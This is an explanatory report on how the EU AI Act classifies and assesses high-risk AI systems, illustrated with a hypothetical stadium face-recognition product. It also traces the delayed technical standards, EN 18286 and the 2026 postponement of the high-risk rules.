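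**Face recognition for police.** Detectives investigating an armed robbery may use face recognition to compare a face from recorded security footage with a database of known offenders, but the Act classes this use as high-risk because it identifies people remotely. The Act bans most police use of live face recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Checking a driver's fingerprint against the one stored on an identity card is not high-risk, because it only confirms that the driver is who they claim to be. The draft guidelines also exclude comparing a custody photograph with a database from the high-risk category, on the grounds that the suspect is actively involved. That is disputable, because people under arrest have little choice about taking part.

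If the developer has fully applied the standards, it can choose internal control even for this system. Otherwise, the market surveillance authority assesses it. Under either route, the police also need authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding, to search recorded footage for a particular suspect. They do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the crime.

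### Powers to extend outside assessment

The Commission can change this arrangement without a new law. Article 43(5) lets it update the two assessment procedures in light of technical progress, and Article 43(6) lets it require a notified body for all or part of the assessment in areas 2 to 8. It would make these changes by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

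Before using this second power, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents or reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Both conditions favour waiting, because there will be no direct evidence on internal control until some time after the rules start to apply in December 2027, and assessment bodies have little reason to hire experts in recruitment or credit scoring while no law obliges anyone to use them. The 2026 list of codes that defines what a notified body may assess reflects this, as it includes only the three biometric uses from Annex III. The Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this.

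The Commission can also add, amend or remove uses in Annex III and change the terms of the exemption, subject to conditions in the Act. It must review the list every year.

The European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems are late. They were due by 2 February 2026, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

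The guidelines will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what Article 6 means. But Secure Privacy expects authorities to start from them, and advises providers who disagree to keep a written record of their reasons. The part on Annex III alone runs to more than 140 pages. A small company must work out from the guidelines whether its product is high-risk, usually without an outside assessor to check its answer.

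## The two assessment procedures in the 2024 Act, step by step

Before sale, providers of stand-alone high-risk systems use either internal control or assessment by a notified body. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the vast majority of systems listed in Annex III will go through internal control. Both procedures apply the same requirements and start from the same technical documentation, but they differ in who examines the evidence and whether anyone can demand more evidence.

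A hypothetical company sells face-recognition software to football clubs. The software compares camera images of spectators arriving at the stadium gates with photographs of 1,000 banned people, and alerts stewards to likely matches. Spectators only have to walk past the cameras, so this is remote biometric identification, and the company may need a notified body. Whether a club may use such software at all also depends on data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in place.

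### What the provider has to show

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the requirements as they stand since July 2026. Under Article 8, a system must meet them in light of its intended purpose and the state of the art. The next seven articles each cover one subject:

- Article 9, risk management: The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. It must also test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The football company could show a risk register with an entry for stewards turning away the wrong person, the measures it took, and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk.
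- Article 10, data: The data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Suitable evidence would be a breakdown of the photographs by age, sex, skin colour, weather and lighting.
- Article 11, technical documentation: The provider must compile a file that demonstrates compliance, and keep it up to date. An assessor could check that the version number in the file matches the software on sale.
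- Article 12, logs: The system must record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the images that led to a match and the people who verified it. A log from a trial match would show whether this works.
- Article 13, information for deployers: The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it. The football company's instructions might give error rates for each sensitivity setting and warn that they rise in heavy rain.
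- Article 14, human oversight: People must be able to understand the system's limits, overrule it and stop it. Before a club acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, although the law may waive this for police, migration and border authorities. The company could feed false matches to stewards in a trial and record how often both of them noticed.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: The system must reach an "appropriate" level of each and keep it throughout its life. Evidence could include tests in poor light and attempts to fool the cameras with printed photographs. A certificate under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme can cover the security part.

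Article 17 requires the company to have a quality management system, with written policies and procedures on 13 subjects, such as data management, testing, incident reports and the responsibilities of managers. The football company, for example, would need a procedure for deciding who approves a new version of the matching software and which tests must come first. Smaller companies can have simpler arrangements if the level of protection stays the same. Banks can mostly rely on the governance rules they already follow.

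The provider gathers the evidence in the technical documentation, which Annex IV divides into nine parts. These cover the system's purpose and versions, how the provider built it, where the data came from and what trade-offs the provider made to meet the requirements. If the provider bought a pre-trained model, it must explain how it used or changed the model. The person responsible must sign and date the test reports. The provider must also justify its choice of metrics, list the standards it applied and include a plan for monitoring the system after sale. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept.

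### Error rates for the football system

Suppose the company runs a trial. It puts 1,000 volunteers on a test list, then records them and 40,000 other people walking through the gates. It counts how many people on the list the software misses and how many of the others it wrongly flags. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Group | People on the list whom the software missed | Other people whom it wrongly flagged |
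|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 24 of 600 (4%) | 4 of 20,000 (0.02%) |
| Lighter-skinned women | 12 of 200 (6%) | 6 of 12,000 (0.05%) |
| Darker-skinned men | 14 of 140 (10%) | 5 of 5,000 (0.10%) |
| Darker-skinned women | 9 of 60 (15%) | 6 of 3,000 (0.20%) |
| Everyone | 59 of 1,000 (5.9%) | 21 of 40,000 (0.05%) |

To produce such a table, the company needs sensitive data about the people in its trial. The Act allows providers to process such data to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

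A false alert for one person in 1,900 sounds rare. But a match with 40,000 similar spectators would produce about 21 of them. If 20 banned people also tried to get in, the software would catch about 19, so more than half of all alerts would be wrong:

share of wrong alerts = 21 ÷ (21 + 19) ≈ 53%

If only five banned people came, the share would be about 82%. The burden would also fall unevenly, because darker-skinned women are ten times as likely as lighter-skinned men to trigger a false alert.

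### Internal control

The company may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Annex VI then requires three checks:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the system, and its monitoring after sale, are consistent with the documentation.

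If the provider is satisfied that the system complies, it signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system. It doesn't have to send the file to anyone, but it must keep it for ten years after the system goes on sale. National authorities can demand evidence of compliance if they give reasons.

Annex VI does not require the person doing the checks to be independent of the development team, so the engineer who built the matching software could also approve its error rates. Under the 2008 product framework, by contrast, accredited in-house departments must take no part in design or sales.

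The second check consists of examining documents, and *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) suggests what this can miss. The researchers assessed the emotion-recognition software of an art installation that changes a film according to the viewer's expression, using a questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer rather than the Annex VI procedure. The software's documentation concentrated on accuracy, which was about 54% for four emotions in the version the researchers rebuilt. They discovered only by testing that version that its confidence in its answers was about 27%, barely above the 25% of a blind guess. The original data also contained no information on sex, age or race, so nobody could have checked whether the software worked equally well across these groups.

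The researchers then improved the software, which raised its accuracy to 68% and its confidence to 79%. The trial covered one small system, and the researchers were assessing their own work, but it still gives a concrete reason not to rely on documents alone. The AI Act requires providers to test their systems, but under internal control nobody else has to check before sale whether they chose the right tests.

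### Assessment by a notified body

The second procedure consists of an audit of the provider's quality management system and an examination of the file for each AI system. The European Commission's *Annex VII*, an online copy of the legal text, sets out the steps.

**Application.** The football company sends a notified body the documents on its quality management system, a list of the AI systems covered by that system, and the technical documentation for each one. It files a separate application to have the football software examined. In both applications, the company declares in writing that it has not filed the same application with another notified body.

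**Audit of the quality system.** The notified body decides whether the company's quality system satisfies Article 17, and gives reasons. Its auditors might pick a recent software update and check the records to see who approved it, which tests the company ran and how it handled later complaints. The company must tell the notified body if it wants to change the system or extend it to another product, and the notified body decides whether a reassessment is necessary.

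**Examination of the file.** The assessors read the technical documentation and, where relevant, get full access to the training, validation and test data, limited to what they need. The company can provide this access remotely. The assessors could check whether any people appear in both the training and the test photographs, because the software would recognise those faces more easily and its error rates would look lower than they should.

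**Further tests.** The notified body can require more evidence or tests. For example, it could ask the company to recruit more darker-skinned women for another trial. If the company's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. This duty is clearer than the one TÜV Rheinland had in the breast implant case, but it only helps if the assessors are sceptical enough to find the company's tests unsatisfactory.

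**Access to the model.** The assessors can also ask for access to the trained model and its parameters, the numbers set during training. They must give reasons, the access must be necessary to assess conformity, and all other reasonable means of checking must have proved insufficient. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply.

Assessors would rarely need this access to check the error rates, because they can measure them by running the software on new images. Access might help if they suspected that someone had tampered with the training data so that the software would fail to recognise anyone wearing a certain pattern, since ordinary tests would probably never include that pattern. However, assessors who have no reason to suspect tampering may struggle to justify the request, so the rule makes it hard to check routinely for hidden faults.

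**Decision.** If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions. Otherwise it refuses and gives detailed reasons. If the system fails because of its training data, the company must retrain it before applying again, and the notified body must explain what was wrong with the data. The company could not just make the software less sensitive and resubmit it. Retraining could be difficult if the company bought the model from a supplier and does not have the original data.

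**Surveillance.** After approval, the notified body carries out periodic audits to check that the company still follows its quality system. It can visit the sites where the company designs, develops and tests its software, and run additional tests on certified systems. Annex VII sets no interval for these audits and, unlike the 2017 medical devices regulation, does not mention unannounced visits. A company could therefore tidy its records before an audit, as the breast implant maker PIP did.

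### What an assessor can test and what is left to judgement

An assessor could verify most of the table by recounting the alerts in the logs and repeating the trial with new volunteers, including at night and in rain. It could also check whether the company set its thresholds before the trial or after seeing the results. If the company had reported only overall figures, its file would be incomplete, because Annex IV requires the file to report accuracy for the specific groups on whom deployers will use the system.

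The assessor should also check the size of each group. The test list included only 60 darker-skinned women, so the software's true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 26%. Even so, the differences between this group and lighter-skinned men are unlikely to be due to chance.

The Act sets no maximum error rate and no maximum difference between groups. *It's complicated* (2025), a paper on the Act's rules against discrimination, points out that the Act regulates conformity assessments without prescribing their specific content. Accuracy must be "appropriate", data "sufficiently representative" and the remaining risk "acceptable". The company chooses its own thresholds, so it could pass by choosing lenient ones.

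One assessor might accept the football system because two stewards check every alert. Another might refuse it because innocent people with darker skin would have to prove their identity far more often. Both could defend their decisions under the Act. Making the system less sensitive would not resolve the disagreement. It would reduce false alerts but let more banned people in, and the Act does not determine which error matters more.

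Autischer and colleagues faced similar choices. They accepted a gap of nearly eight percentage points in accuracy between racial groups. Accuracy was only about 46% for people aged 70 and over, but they had found no more training data for this group, and older people were not the installation's main audience. They added that this problem would have to be solved before a system could be certified for other uses. Under the AI Act, a provider might define its system's intended purpose narrowly enough to exclude groups for whom it works badly. The football company could hardly do that, because a club does not choose who comes to its gates.

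The law has good reason not to set a single error limit, since the same articles cover face recognition, exam marking and credit scoring, and no one limit would suit them all. Standards could set more specific criteria for each use, but most of them are still missing. The Commission must also encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, and its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidance on applying the high-risk requirements. Until more specific criteria exist, the outcome will depend a good deal on who does the assessment.

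### Certificates, declaration, CE mark and registration

Under Article 44, a certificate is valid for at most four years for a system listed in Annex III and at most five years for AI in a regulated product. The notified body can extend it after a reassessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets.

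The Act requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions, including decisions to issue a certificate. Article 44 does not specify who may appeal, who hears the case or how long it may take, so it is unclear whether a supporters' group could challenge the football company's certificate, or whether only the company could challenge a refusal.

Notified bodies must also inform one another when they refuse or withdraw a certificate. A company that is refused one could apply to another body, but that body should know about the refusal.

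Under either procedure, the provider signs the EU declaration of conformity and must keep it for ten years. The declaration names the system and the provider, lists any standards used, and states that the system complies with the Act and, where personal data is involved, with data protection law. If a notified body took part, the declaration also identifies that body and its certificate. As with other CE-marked products, the provider remains responsible even if it has a certificate.

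Software has no casing to print a CE mark on, so the Act provides for a digital one that users can easily reach through the system's interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its number follows the mark, so a club could tell whether an outsider had assessed the football software. Products that go through modules B and C carry no number, so buyers can learn less from the mark.

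The provider must also register itself and the system in an EU database before sale. The entry includes the system's purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, the countries where it is available, the declaration, any certificate and the instructions for use. A football supporter could look up the declared accuracy there, but would not find the test reports or the rest of the technical documentation.

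Some entries are not public. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a restricted section, without their instructions for use. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. Public authorities must also register their own use of most systems listed in Annex III. A private football club doesn't have to register its use, so the database would not show which stadiums use the software.

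### Emergency use before assessment

Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority allow a high-risk system onto its national market before the conformity assessment is complete. The authority must have exceptional reasons, such as public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection or the protection of key infrastructure. The permission lasts for a limited time, during which the provider must finish the assessment without undue delay.

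The authority may give permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. It must therefore judge this quickly, before a full assessment is complete. It informs the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If another state objects, or the Commission considers the permission unlawful, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the permission was justified.

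In the most urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system first and request permission during or after its use. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard all results, though this doesn't undo any arrest officers have already made based on a list of matches.

### Changes after the assessment

AI providers often update their products, so a certificate or declaration may soon describe an older version. A system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A change made after sale is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

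Adding a feature that detects angry fans would give the football company's system a new purpose and would almost certainly be a substantial modification. Changing the colour of the alert button would normally not count as one. Many ordinary updates are harder to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses a recruitment tool whose user retrains it on the latest year of applications, changes the scoring weights or lowers the shortlist cut-off. Each change could affect some groups of applicants more than others, even if nobody alters the code. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose series received support from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

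The Act is not entirely consistent about what counts as a substantial modification. The definition covers a change if compliance "is affected" as a result. Recital 128, which Ferrario (2026) quotes in part in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Read literally, the recital would cover many more updates. It explains the definition but does not replace it, though a cautious provider would take it into account.

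The two procedures also differ in who decides whether a change to the system requires a new assessment. If the system has a certificate, the provider must report any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether it requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider decides. If a club makes a substantial modification on its own, it becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties, including the new assessment.

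For a new assessment, the Commission's Blue Guide allows manufacturers to reuse tests and documents for aspects that a modification does not affect. Schnurr points out that providers can also reduce later work by defining the initial assessment broadly. For example, the football company could test and document its software at several sensitivity settings. If a club later switched between these settings, the company would already have foreseen the change.

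The Act applies the same idea to systems that continue to learn in use. Suppose the football software updates its stored image of a banned person whenever stewards confirm a match, to account for ageing or a new beard. If the company describes these updates in the technical documentation and explains how the system will remain compliant, changes that follow this plan are not a substantial modification. The company must also describe them in the instructions for use.

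If stewards confirmed a false match, the software could learn the wrong face and flag the same innocent person at every game. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk of such feedback loops as far as possible. The company might therefore limit how far a stored image can drift from the original photograph, and restore the original if false alerts rise above a set level. The Act does not cap how much change a provider may plan in advance, but a broad plan is harder to support with evidence because the provider has to show how the system will stay compliant throughout.

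Selling several versions of a system at once raises a related problem. Ferrario imagines a supplier that offers airports two face-recognition systems with the same underlying models and accuracy but different speeds and user interfaces. He argues that the Act provides no test for whether they count as the same system. If a serious fault appears in one, it may be unclear whether an order to correct it also covers the other. The football company would face a similar question if a second club installed its software with cheaper cameras. Ferrario recommends that providers describe the intended purpose more precisely and in terms that others can test.

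The rules are also hard to apply when several AI systems work together. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery, and a second system uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient after the operation. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan it documented in advance, so the update probably needs no new assessment. But the second system now receives scores that differ from those it was tested on, and may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

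The Commission has announced guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr recommends that they include examples of changes that do and do not count, as existing EU guidance on medical device software does.

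## Technical standards and their delay, 2023 to 2026

The AI Act relies on technical standards to turn its broad terms into something a provider can test. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. By October 2026 it had published a reference to only one of them in the Official Journal. That standard covers how a provider organises its work but does not cover the performance of its AI system.

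### From the request to the first citation

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The committee received the Commission's request while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the AI Act, so its experts began work before the law's text was final. In 2024 they declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024). This gave them more control over the content, but probably also more drafting to do.

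In April 2025, the month of the deadline, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) warned of delays and predicted that the drafts would go out for public comment over the summer. In June the Commission updated its request and moved the deadline to August. According to EPRS, CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines.

The two bodies then took emergency measures. On 30 September 2025 their technical board stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes further steps from mid-October, which the two bodies called exceptional and temporary:

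- A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then show them to the working groups for final comments.
- If a draft did well in its public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and anyone can comment, it would skip the usual second vote.
- In that case, the committee would deal with the comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, after publishing the first.

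The aim was to have the standards available by the end of 2026. In December 2025, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments.

The standard on quality management, EN 18286, was the first to reach a public enquiry. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and 17 partner organisations could comment alongside the national bodies, according to Adam Leon Smith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The national bodies held a second vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *EN 18286* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that it gained legal effect on 14 October 2026 through Commission Implementing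 Decision (EU) 2026/2274. That was 18 months after the original deadline for the whole set of standards.

### What EN 18286 requires

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went out for comment, defines quality as compliance with the legal requirements, whereas ordinary quality standards also include customer expectations. The final version may differ in some details.

The company that sells face recognition to football clubs would first list the legal requirements for its software and choose how to meet each one. It could use a harmonised standard, common specifications, another standard or its own solution. If it chose either of the last two, it would have to justify its choice in the technical documentation and provide objective evidence that the software meets the requirement. Top management must provide the necessary resources, and the company must make one specific role accountable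 for overseeing risk management and approving the measures that reduce risk.

The company then translates the law's general terms into requirements for its own software. These requirements must be complete, unambiguous, consistent with one another and possible to verify. "The software must work well for everyone" would be too vague, but "The software must wrongly flag no more than one in 2,000 people in any group" would be specific enough. The software in the invented trial would fail that requirement for darker-skinned men and women. But the draft sets no error rate, so the company could choose a more lenient limit.

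Test plans must set limits for accepting the results and describe the test conditions so that others can reproduce them. The company must validate the software before sale, as well as later changes that are too small to count as substantial modifications. If it buys a model or training data, it must set criteria for choosing the supplier and monitor the supplier's performance. After sale, it must be able to trace which version each club has. If it finds a fault, it must work out whether similar faults exist elsewhere, for example in its other products.

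Standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The draft only recommends that providers consider consulting the people their system may affect, such as football supporters. One of its examples describes consulting workers about AI that recruits or manages them as "essential", but the clause it illustrates contains only the recommendation. The draft also makes a confidential channel for employees to report concerns optional. An auditor would therefore have little basis for failing a provider that consulted nobody.

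### How it differs from ISO/IEC 42001

Companies already certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for AI management systems, will recognise much of EN 18286. The draft matches most of its main clauses to counterparts in the older standard, but its clause on a strategy for legal compliance has none. The rules on documenting faults are identical in both.

Organisations that provide or use AI set their own objectives under ISO/IEC 42001, whereas EN 18286 is for providers and its objectives come from the AI Act. A company could therefore run a sound management system under ISO/IEC 42001 and still sell a product that does not comply with the Act.

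An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a presumption of conformity, because only harmonised standards with a reference in the Official Journal give one. A certified company can reuse its procedures and records, but it has to check them against the AI Act's requirements.

### What the presumption covers

A harmonised standard usually has an annex, called Annex ZA, that matches its clauses to the legal provisions they cover. In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, it lists the following:

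- **Article 17(1), the quality management system:** The standard covers all 13 subjects, but it covers risk management only if the provider uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9.
- **Article 11(1), first sentence:** This is the duty to draw up technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date.
- **Article 72:** This is the duty to monitor systems after sale.
- **Article 17(2), simpler arrangements for smaller companies:** The annex marks this as "Not covered", so a small company gets no presumption that its simplified system is good enough.

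The presumption lasts only as long as the Commission keeps the reference in the Official Journal.

EN 18286 is already useful to a company that sells recruitment software. The company must carry out its own assessment in any case, and one of the three checks under internal control is whether its quality management system complies with Article 17. If the company follows the standard, authorities must presume that the system complies with most of that article.

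EN 18286 does not change who assesses biometric systems, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything". Under Article 43, a biometric provider can choose internal control only if it has applied standards or common specifications for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 mainly addresses Article 17 and covers only one sentence of those eight articles.

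The football company could therefore follow EN 18286 in full and still need a notified body. Unless the Commission fills the gaps with common specifications, biometric providers will have to wait for the last of the remaining drafts before they can use internal control.

### The remaining drafts

EPRS reported in October 2026 that all the other standards were still in development. Three of the main drafts had reached public enquiry by then, according to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entries *AI Risk Management*, *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282* (all 2026).

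| Subject | Draft | Part of the AI Act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Article 9 | Public enquiry began in May 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | Article 10 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Article 10, rules on bias | In development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Articles 12 to 14 | Public enquiry began on 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
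| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Article 15 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Article 15 | Public enquiry began on 7 May 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Assessment procedures | In development |

Comment periods for the risk management draft varied by country. Finland's ran from 10 May to 9 July 2026, according to a notice from its standards body, SFS (*prEN 18228*, 2026). The German standards body, DIN, took comments on a version in German and English until 11 November (*AI Risk Management*, 2026).

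The planned dates leave little room for further delay. EN 18286 was referenced in the Official Journal about three months after its adoption. If the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight comes out on 30 May 2027 and its reference takes as long, providers will be able to rely on it from about the end of August. The rules for biometric systems start to apply on 2 December 2027, so providers would have about three months to apply the standard and complete their own assessment. This draft's public enquiry was due on 12 February 2025, according to the catalogue entry, but began more than 15 months later. A cautious biometric provider would therefore plan to use a notified body.

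CEN and CENELEC are also preparing a technical report on how the standards fit together. Their *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes the report as purely informative, so it will not create a presumption of conformity.

### Why the standards are hard to write

The draft standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to the project description in DIN's *AI Risk Management*. A standard for kettles can set a limit because engineers know how much current is dangerous, but nobody has an equivalent figure for how many innocent supporters a face-recognition system may stop at a stadium gate.

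Fundamental rights make the task harder. The draft of EN 18286 defines the severity of a risk to these rights by several factors, including the nature and strength of the harm, how many people it affects, whether it is reversible and whether it affects children, but does not require a numerical score. It suggests checking whether measures against such risks work by testing in real conditions or by consulting affected groups, independent experts or the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. These steps do not produce a limit that a standard could set for every provider.

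Accepted test methods are often missing even for technical properties. The general accuracy standard that JTC 21 is working on will need methods for evaluating computer vision and language-processing systems, which separate projects are still developing. The data standard likewise builds on the bias standard. A delay in one project can therefore delay another.

The committee must also choose how detailed to make the standards. General standards may add little to the wording of the Act, while more detailed ones would need test methods and limits for each use and would take longer to write. The emergency measures can shorten the drafting and voting, but any missing test methods would still have to be developed.

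### The dispute over private rule-making

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but those for AI will have considerable legal force. The standards, which private organisations are writing, will help determine whether anyone outside the company that makes a face-recognition system checks it before sale.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission oversees this standard-setting work. The complainant had questioned the Commission in December 2024 and met its officials in January 2025. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the complainant argued that standard-setting should be subject to duties of transparency, participation and respect for the rule of law, and asked for the affiliations of the experts involved.

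The Commission had told the complainant that JTC 21 members share the minutes and participant list among themselves, but that data protection and copyright prevented wider publication of the minutes. The European Ombudsman said this raised questions about who takes part and what interests they represent. The Commission replied in detail in February 2026. In a later letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman wrote that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the committee and how its officials take part, but that important issues remained. On 27 November 2026, she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

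CEN and CENELEC reply that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, including small companies, academics and non-governmental organisations. A task group encourages underrepresented groups to take part, and the trade union confederation and the consumer organisation ANEC have provided its co-chairs. ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents the standard as a stronger safeguard for consumers against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. People who belong to no standards body can comment during a public enquiry. The Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a standard it considers inadequate, so CEN and CENELEC cannot create the presumption of conformity on their own.

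These safeguards only partly answer the complaint. Outsiders can read and criticise a draft, but without minutes and affiliations they cannot easily tell who pressed for a weaker requirement. The October 2025 measures also made participation less effective, because if a draft skips the second vote, the first version may gain legal force uncorrected even when a trade union or consumer group has made a valid objection.

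Access to finished standards has improved in law. In March 2024 the Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, in a case that Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know brought against the European Commission. In a later decision, the Commission acknowledges that people may therefore request access to such standards under EU rules on public documents (European Commission, 2024). The ruling does not give the public access to the committee's discussions.

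The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups. Its *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* calls for funding to help smaller companies, trade unions and civil society take part in standardisation, and for clearer governance of technical committees. It also insists that standards must not regulate workers' rights or collective bargaining. This limit may be hard to keep for AI that recruits or manages people, because a standard on human oversight could affect how a workplace operates. The Commission is preparing a revision of the EU's standardisation regulation. Speakers at a hearing in March 2026 discussed how the revision could make the process faster and more inclusive, according to EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026). The emergency measures show that these two goals can conflict.

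### Common specifications and general-purpose models

Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications itself if the standards bodies reject its request, miss the deadline, deliver standards that do not match the request, or fail to address fundamental rights sufficiently. The Commission must also find that no reference to a suitable harmonised standard has appeared in the Official Journal and that none is likely to appear within a reasonable period. Providers that follow common specifications benefit from a presumption of conformity, while others must show that their own solution is at least equivalent.

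CEN and CENELEC have missed the deadline twice, and the Commission has so far given them more time. Several drafts are in public enquiry, which would make it harder for the Commission to argue that no standard is coming. The missing standards were one reason the 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules. The Ombudsman's inquiry asked whether the Commission would also consider using common specifications to replace deficient standards.

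Common specifications would make the Commission, a public institution, responsible for the text, which would partly answer the objection to private rule-making. But the Commission would also lack test methods and would probably have to consult many of the same experts.

EPRS found that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Commission points providers of these models to the voluntary Code of Practice as a comparable tool, but following the Code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

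## The 2026 amendment and the dates that now apply

When the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act in November 2025, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply in less than nine months, and none of the technical standards was ready. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of these systems another 16 months to comply. It also gave companies more time to launch high-risk systems that may never have to undergo a conformity assessment.

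### A start date tied to standards

The European Commission did not propose a fixed start date. Its plan of 19 November 2025 worked as follows:

1. The Commission would adopt a decision confirming that adequate support for providers was available. This could mean harmonised standards, common specifications or its own guidelines.
2. The rules would start six months after that decision for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 12 months after it for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.
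3. If the decision came late or never came, the rules would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

For example, if the Commission had confirmed the support measures on 1 February 2027, a provider of recruitment software would have had to comply from 1 August 2027.

The Commission argued that companies faced higher costs because standards and guidance were missing and member states were late in appointing authorities and assessment bodies. It estimated that the whole proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million, but this figure includes savings from many changes besides the delay. It did not carry out an impact assessment, on the grounds that the amendments were "technical in nature" and left no policy options worth comparing. That is hard to accept for the postponement, because the Commission could have compared delays of different lengths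 or estimated how many systems would escape the rules under each.

The plan also made it hard for companies to prepare. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a law firm's commentary, pointed out that nobody knew when the Commission would decide, or even whether the amendment would pass. The firm advised its clients to keep working towards compliance.

### The arguments over delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, called in an open letter for a two-year pause. The amendment granted a delay of 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for products. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, says the delay is meant to ensure that standards, guidelines and national authorities are in place before enforcement begins.

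This argument is strongest for biometric systems. Without standards, their providers would have needed a notified body, and few organisations were able to become one. The argument is weaker for hiring or credit-scoring software, whose providers assess their own systems whether or not standards exist. Without standards, they would have had to work out what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, which is costly and uncertain but possible.

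Civil-society groups opposed the amendment as part of a wider package that also changed data protection law. In November 2025, more than 120 organisations signed an open letter calling the package a rollback of fundamental rights. The delay leaves the public with less protection. A job applicant rejected by a program in early 2027, for example, can rely on discrimination and data protection law, but not on the AI Act's rules on data quality or human oversight.

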